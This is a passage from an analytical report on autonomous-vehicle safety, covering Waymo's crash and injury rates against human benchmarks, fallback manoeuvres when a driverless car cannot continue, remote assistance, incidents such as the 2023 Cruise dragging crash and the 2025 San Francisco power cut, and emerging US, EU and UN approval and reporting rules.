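1. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, without freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two cars collide, each has been in a crash, and a fleet's own record counts its car once. In 2022, the US had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so mixing up the two would make a robotaxi look almost twice as bad as it is.
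3. For injury crashes, it adds the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because human crash rates are usually higher in dense districts.

The third and fourth steps raise the benchmark, which makes Waymo look better. The table shows how much they raise it, in human injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Human rate in Teoh and colleagues | The same, plus unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
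|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the IIHS and Waymo figures are almost the same after the correction for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high, partly because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's is weighted towards the dense streets its cars use.

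Waymo's method comes closer to measuring how people drive on those particular streets, which is the right comparison, but it depends on more modelling. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts. Replacing that benchmark with the corrected IIHS rates in all four cities would lower the estimated reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 68%.

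### Old miles and new software

These figures combine every version of Waymo's software since the driverless service began. Each new driving policy starts with no record of its own. Miles driven by earlier versions are still relevant because most of the system stays the same and Waymo tests each version before release, but nobody can say exactly how relevant they are.

Combining miles from different software versions can hide a bad release. Suppose a fleet drives 95 million miles with one version and then 5 million with a new one that crashes ten times as often. The combined crash rate is only 45% higher than the old version's. If the old version's crash rate was 80% below that of human drivers, the combined rate would still be 71% below it, even though the new version crashes twice as often as human drivers do.

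Waymo replies that dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes per version for a reliable comparison. It adds that researchers also pool different manufacturers' systems when they study features such as automatic braking. More than a third of the miles are also recent, dating from the first half of 2026. In the four cities with data for both periods, the injury crash rate was 0.71 per million miles up to December 2025 and about 0.6 in the next six months. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that newer versions are worse.

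Frequent events such as injury crashes can reveal a bad version of the driving software quickly. Waymo's cars drive about 16 million miles a month and have around 11 injury crashes in that distance, while average human drivers would have about 60. A version no better than human drivers would therefore stand out within weeks. Deaths are too rare to reveal a bad version that quickly, since at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 84% of months would pass without one.

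### Three deaths

By August 2026, at least three people had died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. The first of these crashes was in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Boing Boing (2025) reported that another driver then ran over the motorcyclist and fled.

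The third death was in Dallas. According to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*, a driver hit a man who was crossing the street away from a crosswalk, pushing him into a Waymo travelling the other way. *Waymo Fatality Likely Not-At-Fault* (Templeton, 2026) puts the first vehicle's speed at 35 mph and the Waymo's at 5 mph, so the Waymo is unlikely to have caused the fatal injuries. Police found nobody at fault, according to Axios.

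None of these deaths appears to have been the Waymo's fault, but Templeton suggests that in Tempe the car might have been able to notice that the motorcycle was not slowing down, abandon its turn and accelerate away.

Two of the three fatal crashes fall within Waymo's 271 million miles. The third, in Dallas, happened later and in a city the data doesn't cover. Two crashes give a rate of 0.7 per 100 million miles, and the factor of 6.3 for two events gives a 95% upper limit of 2.3.

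Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This rate is higher than the national death rate partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts twice. At the human rate, a fleet driving 271 million miles would be involved in about six fatal crashes on average, with a 6% chance of two or fewer. Waymo's record therefore suggests that its cars are involved in fatal crashes less often than human drivers, but 6% is just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. Waymo also says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

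A single crash can still change the conclusion. If Waymo reached 400 million miles with three fatal crashes, the chance of so few at the human rate would be about 2%. With four, it would be about 6%. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that a crash involving two Waymo cars in November 2026 left one person with life-threatening injuries.

The count could instead include only deaths that a Waymo caused. There seem to be none so far, which gives an upper limit of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. But a fair comparison would also have to leave out human drivers who were not to blame, which would bring the human rate below 2.2.

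The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from its benchmark. The upper limit for three events is 7.8, which is still 87% below the benchmark. Three may be an undercount, because the IIHS study found two driverless Waymo crashes with serious injuries by the end of 2024, and two fatal ones followed in 2025. Waymo counts a crash in this category only if police rate someone's injury as incapacitating or fatal in their report, and it lists the case as unknown until it has that report. A few more cases would still leave the total far below 58.

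The headline of Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) gives the answer "We Don't Know". That is still fair for deaths, but not for injuries where Waymo operates.

### Which crashes and which miles count

The IIHS result depends on which crashes three people judged to be worth reporting. Without that step, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is almost twice the human rate. That comparison is unfair because human drivers do not report every scrape. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that around half of human crashes go unreported.

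The researchers' judgements would also have to be very wrong to reverse the result. Waymo would reach the human rate only if about 139 of the 308 Waymo incidents they dismissed, or 45%, were reportable crashes. Among all the incidents they dismissed, including other companies', 16% had some police involvement. If the same share of Waymo's 308 were reportable, its rate would rise to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate. Counting airbag deployments requires no such judgement, and the reduction in them is similar to the reduction in injuries.

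The mix of roads is harder to account for. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Slow streets may have many collisions, but these tend to be less severe. On the other hand, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. Researchers cannot correct for either difference because nobody has mileage broken down by speed limit or light. Waymo's benchmark adjusts for location but not for time of day. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and none of the cities has much snow, so the results don't apply to freeways or to a city with icy winters.

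The mileage also comes from Waymo. The company must report its crashes to the regulator, but no national rule requires it to report its miles, and an inflated total would make its crash rate look lower. However, the difference in the IIHS study would disappear only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles instead of the 50 million it reported. An exaggeration that large seems unlikely, though mandatory reporting would remove the doubt. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report monthly mileage by location and by whether anyone was supervising the car.

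Empty cars also reduce the number of injuries, because they have nobody inside to get hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars were empty, and 81% of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was on board. Waymo points out that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Since airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, empty seats probably explain only a small part of the reduction. They are also a real safety benefit, unless empty trips add much traffic.

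Even if the cars crash less often than the average driver, they may still crash more often than a competent and careful one. No one knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated directly. Insurance data offer a partial substitute. A study of 25 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for people driving recent models. This largely answers the objection that Waymo benefits from comparison with old cars, but the people driving recent models can still include drunk drivers.

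### Harms that the crash rate leaves out

A car can contribute to a crash without touching anything. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a lane. About two minutes later, an SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an article in the technology newsletter Understanding AI, reconstructs the crash from Waymo's report to the regulator.

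Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so it leaves out crashes like this one. Waymo excludes them because police data do not count untouched human-driven cars either. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it would understate the harm if robotaxis stop in dangerous places more often than people do.

The newsletter's review covers 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one involved a moving Waymo hitting someone when the Waymo could plausibly share the blame. It struck a child near a school in Santa Monica at 6 mph after braking from 17 mph. Most of the other possible mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. The crash descriptions come from Waymo, which has an interest in making its cars look safe.

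Other dangerous behaviour never causes a crash. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Austin's school district had ticketed Waymo 25 times since August 2025 for illegally passing school buses with their stop signs out. No child had been hit. The Dallas Observer (2026) reported that a public log in Austin listed 31 incidents with automated cars so far in 2026. In March, a Waymo blocked an ambulance near a mass shooting.

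People also pass school buses illegally, and nobody knows how often they do so per mile, so the tickets cannot show that Waymo is worse than human drivers in this respect. They do show a repeated fault that a low crash rate had not revealed, and that a careful driver would have corrected before getting 25 tickets. To catch such faults, a regulator has to count violations and obstructions separately from crashes, ideally per mile.

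### Fleets without published miles or crashes

Nobody can make a similar comparison for most other companies. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed, but they could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published comparable mileage.

Between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, the robotaxi company Zoox reported five crashes with injuries and the shuttle operator May Mobility reported two, by Understanding AI's count. Some of these cars had safety drivers. Tesla reported none in that period, after two in July 2025, but it removes almost all the important details from its crash reports. All three fleets are much smaller than Waymo's, so a low count could simply mean they drove few miles.

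The Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that its cars had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. If there were no deaths in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 2.5 per 100 million miles. But the Chinese government does not publish crash data, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone died.

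## What the car does when it cannot continue

A driverless car that stops in the wrong place can cause harms that a crash rate does not count. Developers program these cars to stop when they meet a problem they cannot handle, because standing still is usually safer than driving on without a sound plan. But a stopped car can still be hit, trap someone or block an ambulance.

### A manoeuvre and the state it leads to

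Fallback is what the automated driving system (ADS) or a person does when the ADS cannot continue the trip as planned. Under the European Commission's regulation, a minimal risk manoeuvre aims to minimise risks in traffic by stopping the car safely. The stable, stopped state that follows is called a minimal risk condition, and it must reduce the risk of a crash. For example, a car might steer onto the hard shoulder and brake (the manoeuvre), then stand there with its hazard lights on (the condition).

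Despite the word "minimal", this definition does not require the lowest possible risk. A car with a failed camera that stops in the middle lane of a motorway may be less likely to crash than if it had driven on, but its risk is still far from minimal. The UN's 2026 rules use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". A late amendment, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, replaced the remaining uses of "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

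Older definitions did not always require the car to stop. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), a glossary entry from BSI, the British standards body, gives two versions. The January 2020 version describes a state in which a collision is as unlikely as possible, which could include driving slowly to the next exit. The June version requires the vehicle to be stable and stopped.

### Who performs the fallback

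The answer depends on the level of automation, on SAE's scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | Who drives | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | A person, with or without assistance | The same person, who should already be watching the road |
| 3 | The ADS, within its operational design domain (ODD) | A person in the vehicle, when the system prompts them |
| 4 | The ADS, within its ODD | The ADS |
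| 5 | The ADS, wherever a person could drive | The ADS |

Level 3 is the difficult case because the person may be reading or asleep. In the simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, the slowest driver took 25.7 seconds to resume control. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a car covers more than 600 metres in that time. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council therefore proposed clarifying the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under the proposal, a system that relies on a person would have to stop the car itself if there is too little time for a handover or the person does not respond.

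### From the first warning to recovery

A driverless car under the EU regulation goes through roughly these steps:

1. **It detects a problem.** The ADS has to diagnose its own faults and recognise the limits of its ODD, including rain, fog, darkness and missing lane markings. It also has to anticipate leaving the ODD, so that it does not discover the snow only when it is driving in it. A crash or a passenger's request can also start the process.
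2. **It chooses a response.** A small fault may only require a lower speed. If the car can no longer perform the whole driving task, it has to stop in the "safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. That may be a parking space, the shoulder or the lane it is in.
3. **It brakes and warns others.** The car aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s², unless it has a severe failure. It tells its passengers that it is stopping and signals to other road users, for instance with hazard lights. If the brakes or steering are damaged, it has to plan the stop around what still works.
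4. **It alerts a remote helper,** if the manufacturer's safety concept includes one.
5. **It resumes the trip, or someone recovers it.** The car may move off only after its self-checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

If the car cannot drive itself away, a person nearby may be able to move it. The regulation allows manual control for this purpose at up to 6 km/h. The person may use a handheld remote control if they are within 10 metres of the car and can see it directly. Otherwise the car has to wait for a tow truck.

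### Six seconds to stop, twenty-two to pull over

The time a car needs to stop is its speed divided by its deceleration, and the distance is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. From 25 m/s at 4 m/s², this gives

t = 25 / 4 = 6.25 seconds and d = 25² / (2 × 4) = 78 metres

If the system takes half a second to respond, the car travels another 12.5 metres. Braking at 8 m/s² would halve the braking time and distance, but would give the driver behind less time to react.

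During those six seconds, some part of the system still has to steer and brake. The car can follow a fail-safe plan that it calculated before the fault, but that plan cannot account for a pedestrian who steps out afterwards.

Pulling over takes longer than stopping in the lane. Suppose a usable shoulder begins 300 metres ahead. The car slows to 15 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s², which takes 5 seconds and 100 metres. It then drives the remaining 200 metres in about 13 seconds and brakes to a halt on the shoulder in just under 4. The whole manoeuvre takes 22 seconds, so the damaged system has to keep working for 16 seconds longer.

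Those extra seconds are probably worth it if one camera out of many has failed, because stopping in a live lane can be very dangerous. If the lane carries 1,500 cars an hour and recovery takes 20 minutes, 500 drivers have to notice the stationary car and avoid it. If one of them comes round a wet bend at 25 m/s, sees the car 80 metres ahead, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s², they will hit it at about 50 km/h. But if all the cameras have failed, driving blind for 16 more seconds is likely to be worse than stopping in the lane.

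### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

Self-checks can detect a dead camera, but not when a learned policy misinterprets images from a working one. The policy produces a path for any input, even a scene unlike anything in its training data, so the system needs a separate signal that the path may be unreliable.

One way to detect an unfamiliar scene is to train several copies of the policy from different random starting points and compare their plans. On a familiar road the plans are nearly the same. If one copy would pass an overturned lorry on the left, another would pass it on the right and a third would drive on as if the road were clear, the disagreement is a warning. Another method is to train a network to predict or reconstruct ordinary scenes and measure its error, which tends to be larger for scenes it has not learned. *ExploreVLA* (Sheng et al.) used a related signal to encourage novelty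 in training. A car on the road could instead slow down when the signal is high.

Neither method measures danger directly. Copies trained on the same recordings can agree because they all make the same mistake. A carnival float on the far side of a fence is unfamiliar but harmless, while a child behind a parked van is a hazard even though the policy has encountered such scenes thousands of times.

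False alarms are a serious problem because the software checks so often. Suppose it checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm on one check in a million. That is one false alarm every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 14 hours a day would have about 500 false alarms a day. If a car really needs to stop once every 1,000 hours, the fleet would have only 14 genuine cases a day, and 97% of its alarms would be false.

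The developer could make the detector less sensitive. Suppose this cuts false alarms to 50 a day but raises the share of real problems the detector misses from 1% to 10%. Each day, the fleet then makes about 450 fewer unnecessary stops but misses about 1.3 more real problems. The change improves safety only if missing a real problem is less than 360 times as dangerous as an unnecessary stop. An unnecessary stop may be almost harmless on a quiet street but can kill on a motorway, so one threshold is unlikely to suit both.

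Requiring an alarm to persist before the car responds also reduces false alarms, but it delays the response, as it did by one second for Uber's car in Tempe. A graded response is often better. The car can slow down as soon as the alarm starts, since slowing is easy to reverse, and stop only if the alarm persists.

A car begins a fallback only if its system detects a problem, and systems in service still miss some. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its freeway operations after its cars drove through construction zones at speed.

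### A pedestrian beneath the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise explained the second movement in a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some side collisions. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the woman's legs were visible to a side camera but that the software did not track them. The car ended its manoeuvre early because one rear wheel, which was on her leg,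 turned at a different speed from the others, and the car's diagnostics treated this as a possible sensor fault.

The car was therefore already stationary when it began the manoeuvre that was supposed to reduce the risk. Pulling over is a sensible default after a scraped door on a busy road, but it is dangerous when a person may be under the car. The software chose to pull over because of a wrong classification. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

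The EU regulation might not have prevented this. After a crash, the ADS has to aim to stop and then aim to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it may not resume normal operation until a self-check or an operator has confirmed that the car is in a safe state. The Cruise car likewise stopped and then attempted such a manoeuvre. The regulation's general duty to protect people outside the vehicle is a reason against moving the car, but it does not specify a default. A safer default would be to stay put after any collision until the system can account for everyone who was near the car. The car would then sometimes block a lane after a minor scrape, but this is usually a minor drawback.

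### Helpers who may not drive

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or approves a plan, and the ADS continues to drive. In remote driving, that person steers and brakes. Suppose a car stops behind an unloading lorry. A remote assistant might look at the camera images and confirm that the car may cross the solid line to pass. The car would still choose its path and brake for an oncoming cyclist, whereas a remote driver would have to spot the cyclist and apply the brakes.

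Remote driving depends much more heavily on the connection than remote assistance does. If images and commands take a total of 0.2 seconds to travel, a car at 15 m/s moves 3 metres during that delay, in addition to the distance it covers while the driver reacts. If the connection fails, a remotely driven car has no driver, while a car that uses a remote assistant can wait, provided it is in a reasonable place to do so.

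The European Commission's regulation forbids the "remote intervention operator" to drive. The operator may:

- activate, restart or deactivate the ADS
- ask it to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre
- confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the car is stationary
- change the route or the stopping points
- help passengers, who must be able to call the operator from inside the car

After a fallback, the operator may also ask the ADS to move the car to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. At that speed, clearing a 30-metre junction takes 18 seconds. This helps only if the ADS can still drive. If the computer that plans the path has failed, the operator can call for help but cannot move the car. The European Commission's amendment of March 2026 kept this division of roles between the operator and the ADS.

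Remote assistance also adds a source of error. The ADS can ignore an approval if it detects an obstacle in the way. But it often requests help because it cannot interpret the scene, and then it may be unable to detect that the answer is wrong.

The UN rules are less developed on this point. UNECE's *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, a proposal for the next version of the rules, counts 19 references to remote functions in the UN text but only one definition, for remote termination. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK proposed four categories in October 2026: remote termination, which disables an ADS feature until someone lifts the ban; remote fleet management, which only observes the cars; remote assistance; and remote driving. The UK also suggested possible requirements for how an ADS should behave when it expects remote support and does not get it.

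### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions, some for long enough to hold up traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some had to wait in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It said that it would now adapt them to the size of the fleet and give the cars information about power cuts, so that they could proceed more decisively.

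A simple model shows how quickly such a queue can build up. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If each of 1,000 cars asks for help once an hour, about 17 requests arrive every minute and the assistants cope easily. If a power cut makes each moving car ask once every ten minutes, 100 requests arrive every minute at first. The queue grows until 600 cars are stuck and the 400 still moving send only 40 requests a minute. Each stuck car then waits about 15 minutes for an answer.

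| Response to the power cut | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Twice as many assistants | 200 | 2.5 minutes |
| Cars ask half as often | 200 | 5 minutes |
| Cars ask a quarter as often | Few | Usually short |

These numbers are invented, and the model is too optimistic in one respect. A stuck car can block other cars, which may then request help as well. Mobile networks can also slow down or fail in a power cut, so the requests may not get through.

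Asking before entering a dark junction was a reasonable precaution for each car, but it caused harm when hundreds of cars did it at once. Human drivers also block junctions in a power cut, but they do not all wait for an answer from the same 20 people. A test with one car would not reveal this problem, so a developer has to test the fallback for a whole fleet with its remote support overloaded or missing.

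### In the way of an ambulance

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). Driverless cars were driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances (Popa, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, 2026). The agency wanted solutions by the end of the month. The US Department of Transportation called a car that cannot interact safely with emergency crews "a danger to the general public" (Law360, *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*).

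Driving into an emergency scene and blocking an ambulance need different remedies. A car that drives past a police cordon has failed to recognise the scene and should have stopped earlier. A car that blocks an ambulance may have recognised that something was wrong and stopped, which is the standard response. It needs to move out of the way, perhaps by reversing or mounting a kerb, the manoeuvres a cautious system is least likely to attempt in a crowded, unfamiliar scene.

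Regulators disagree about how much of this work emergency crews should do. Under draft UN guidance from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, an ADS needs a strategy for responding to instructions such as "pull over", "move out of the way" or "avoid this road", whether they come by siren, loudspeaker or sign. But the manufacturer may meet part of this requirement by other means, including remote intervention or letting the police officer or firefighter drive the car. In an interview a week after the demand, Morrison rejected the idea of having crews drive the car. Claims Journal quotes him as saying that crews who arrive at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off".

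Morrison's objection seems right for the first minutes of an emergency, when every crew member has another job. A remote assistant does not take anyone away from the scene, but may be slow to answer, particularly if a disaster has stopped many cars at once. The best protection is probably to keep the cars away, for example by sending the emergency's location to the whole fleet so that other cars take another route.

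The government has acted more slowly than it required the companies to. In the same interview, Morrison said that NHTSA would meet developers in the coming weeks. He also announced plans for binding requirements on how automated cars behave, with performance tests. Officials hope to complete these before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. On 31 July, NHTSA began to update its voluntary guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The update may include chapters on interactions with emergency crews, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. The public has until 31 July 2027 to comment.

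### Must a company report a stop in an unsafe place?

The UN rules require manufacturers to report when an ADS fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to. In 2026, the experts drafting the guidance on those rules disagreed about whether this requirement covers a car that stops, but in a dangerous place.

SAE argued in April that it does not. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place and does not require a report when a car reaches the condition in one. The regulation also does not require a report under this heading if the car gets into a conflict with other road users on the way. In July, the drafting group removed the provisions about the choice of stopping place from the guidance. It added a different test, also described by GlobalAutoRegs, under which a fallback counts as a failure if the car does not reach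 a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case sets out. The group postponed deciding how to treat a stopping place that contributes to a collision before the car has moved away.

If companies were asked to report "unsafe" stops without a definition of the term, one might report every stop in a lane and another only those on railway crossings, and the more honest company would look worse. California's disengagement figures had the same weakness. Companies would also have a reason to make their cars less willing to stop if stopping counted against them but driving on did not.

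But without reports of where cars stop, a fallback can fail at its purpose and still be recorded as a success. SAE itself proposed guidance under which every ADS must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving its ODD, whether or not a person is available to take over. Regulators cannot tell how often cars achieve that aim without those reports. The new test also depends on what the manufacturer wrote in its safety case. If the safety case allows stopping in the lane, a car that does so in front of a fire station has still behaved as intended.

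The San Francisco cases show how much this could miss. The Cruise car stopped twice and, between the stops, responded as its developer had specified for the type of collision it had wrongly detected. The Waymo cars at dark junctions were waiting for an answer, so they may not have begun a fallback. Neither case is clearly a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition. Manufacturers have to report collisions separately, which would have covered the Cruise crash, but a car that only blocks a road may leave no such record. It could still violate a separate UN requirement not to disrupt traffic unreasonably, which GlobalAutoRegs also lists. The guidance on that requirement mostly explains which disruptions are acceptable, such as waiting for a gap at a junction.

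Regulators could avoid the argument about what is "unsafe" by collecting facts that need no judgement. Companies could report every stop outside a parking space that lasts longer than, say, two minutes, with its location, its duration and whether the car was in a traffic lane. Much of this information already exists, because the EU regulation requires the car to record the time and its position whenever it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre or reaches a minimal risk condition. California already requires some companies to report immobilised vehicles. This threshold would include some harmless stops, but regulators could sort them afterwards by the same criteria for every company. It would also have included many of the stoppages in the power cut, whether or not anyone called them fallbacks.

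The UN's experts have yet to agree on what a fallback should achieve. Under UNECE's draft guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, but it may stop in the lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. In September 2026, Canada proposed requiring the ADS to select a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That would at least let an assessor examine the choice of stopping place. The UK listed open questions about how to assess the risk of a stop and what the car has to do afterwards. A new working group takes up these questions in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its draft rules are due by January 2029.

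## How approval, staged release and recall set the limits

Before a driverless car enters service, someone must decide whether the evidence about its crashes, violations and fallbacks is good enough. In the United States the manufacturer decides, and the federal regulator can intervene afterwards. In the EU a public authority must approve the car first, and Britain is building a similar system. Developers and regulators increasingly organise the evidence as a safety case.

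### A safety case for a stopped school bus

A safety case begins with a broad claim, such as "this car is safe enough to carry passengers in Austin". The developer splits it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly, and states the assumptions that connect them.

One hazard is that a car passes a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing and hits a child crossing the road. In an invented example, a fleet meets 18,000 such buses a year, and the developer allows one wrongful pass in 10,000 encounters, or 1.8 a year. A car can pass wrongly by missing the signals or by moving off too early, so the developer gives each error half the limit, one in 20,000.

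| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the bus and its signals | Recorded and simulated encounters | A type of bus missing from the recordings |
| It stays put until the signals are off | Simulated encounters of varying length | A software change that gives the car a reason to move |
| If it passes anyway, it still brakes for a child | Track tests with dummies, and simulation | A child hidden by the bus |
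| The company notices wrongful passes quickly | Vehicle logs, and reports from schools | Passes that nobody logs or reports |

By the 3/n rule, showing an error rate below one in 20,000 takes 60,000 encounters without an error. The fleet would need more than three years to meet that many buses, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation. The safety case also needs evidence that the simulated buses and children are realistic.

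Suppose a child is in the car's path in one of 50 wrongful passes, and the car fails to brake in time in one of 100 of those cases. The fleet would then hit a child about once in 2,800 years. But this estimate assumes that a car that has failed to detect the bus is no more likely than usual to fail to detect the child, and low sun could hide both. If the car failed to brake in time in half of the cases where a child was in its path, the estimate would be once in 56 years. A reviewer therefore has to examine how the claims depend on each other as well as the evidence for each.

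### Waymo's twelve criteria

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo describe how the company uses twelve criteria to judge whether a new release is ready.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, functional gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
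| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its test |
| Collision avoidance | How well the car handles conflicts that others start |
| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles, by severity |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scores and violation rates for traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
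| High severity | Scenes that could cause serious injuries, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and actual behaviour, with deadlines for closing them |
| Field safety | Problems in service, and whether to suspend it |

Waymo predicts the crash rate by combining real collisions with simulations of how near misses could have ended. It compares the result with a human benchmark and with its own earlier releases. The collision avoidance test uses a more demanding benchmark, a model of an unimpaired driver who is already watching the conflict.

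Waymo does not combine the twelve results into one score. Favarò and colleagues say nobody can yet calculate a single total from such different sources of risk. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. Keeping the results separate leaves more to judgement, and people keen to launch may give the favourable results more weight. Waymo tries to prevent this by setting the target for each criterion before the evaluation starts.

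The specialists responsible for each method report how the release did, a steering committee of senior staff drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. Another team, which did not develop the methods, writes the safety case and looks for weaknesses in them.

All of these people work for Waymo, and Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, so outsiders can judge whether the criteria are sensible but not whether a release met them. The paper says industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum values, but should first agree on what to measure.

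### Approval for some roads and some miles

The Safety Board also decides how to release the software. It can leave new conditions, such as denser fog, out of the operational design domain (ODD) and introduce the release gradually across the fleet. It can also cap the fleet's total mileage and divide the permitted miles between cities. For example, the ODD may include rain in two cities, but Waymo may know less about how the car performs in the rain in one of them.

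A mileage cap limits the harm when the crash rate is uncertain. Suppose engineers expect 0.01 serious crashes per million miles from a new release but cannot rule out 0.1. If the release is capped at 2 million miles, even the higher rate means 0.2 serious crashes on average. Without the cap, at Waymo's recent pace of about 16 million miles a month, the higher rate would mean an average of 1.6 in the first month.

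Waymo has also generally added passengers in stages, starting with employees and then members of the public. Employees in Phoenix began taking driverless freeway rides in early 2024, and the public could take them from November 2025. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* listed seven more cities in Waymo's expansion plans around the end of that year, including Detroit, which has snowy winters. A good record in Phoenix is little evidence of how well the cars drive on snow, so each expansion into new conditions like these needs new evidence.

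Expanding a fleet adds risk even if the software gets no worse. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) cites October 2026 reports that Waymo planned to increase its fleet fivefold to 20,000 cars. If each car drove as much as before and the violation rate stayed the same, there would be five times as many violations.

### The UN rules of June 2026

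On 24 June 2026, after about ten years of work, a UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving systems (ADS), a UN Regulation and a global technical regulation. Their main requirements are similar:

1. **A safety management system.** The manufacturer needs processes for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the ADS, and auditors examine them.
2. **Tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads.** The manufacturer also has to show that its simulator and other test environments are credible.
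3. **A safety case.** It has to show that the ADS can safely perform the whole driving task.
4. **Monitoring in service.** The manufacturer keeps checking how the cars perform after deployment and reports the results.

The cars also need a data recorder so that authorities can examine what happened, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The accompanying guidance includes tests that authorities can use to check whether the manufacturer's evidence matches the car.

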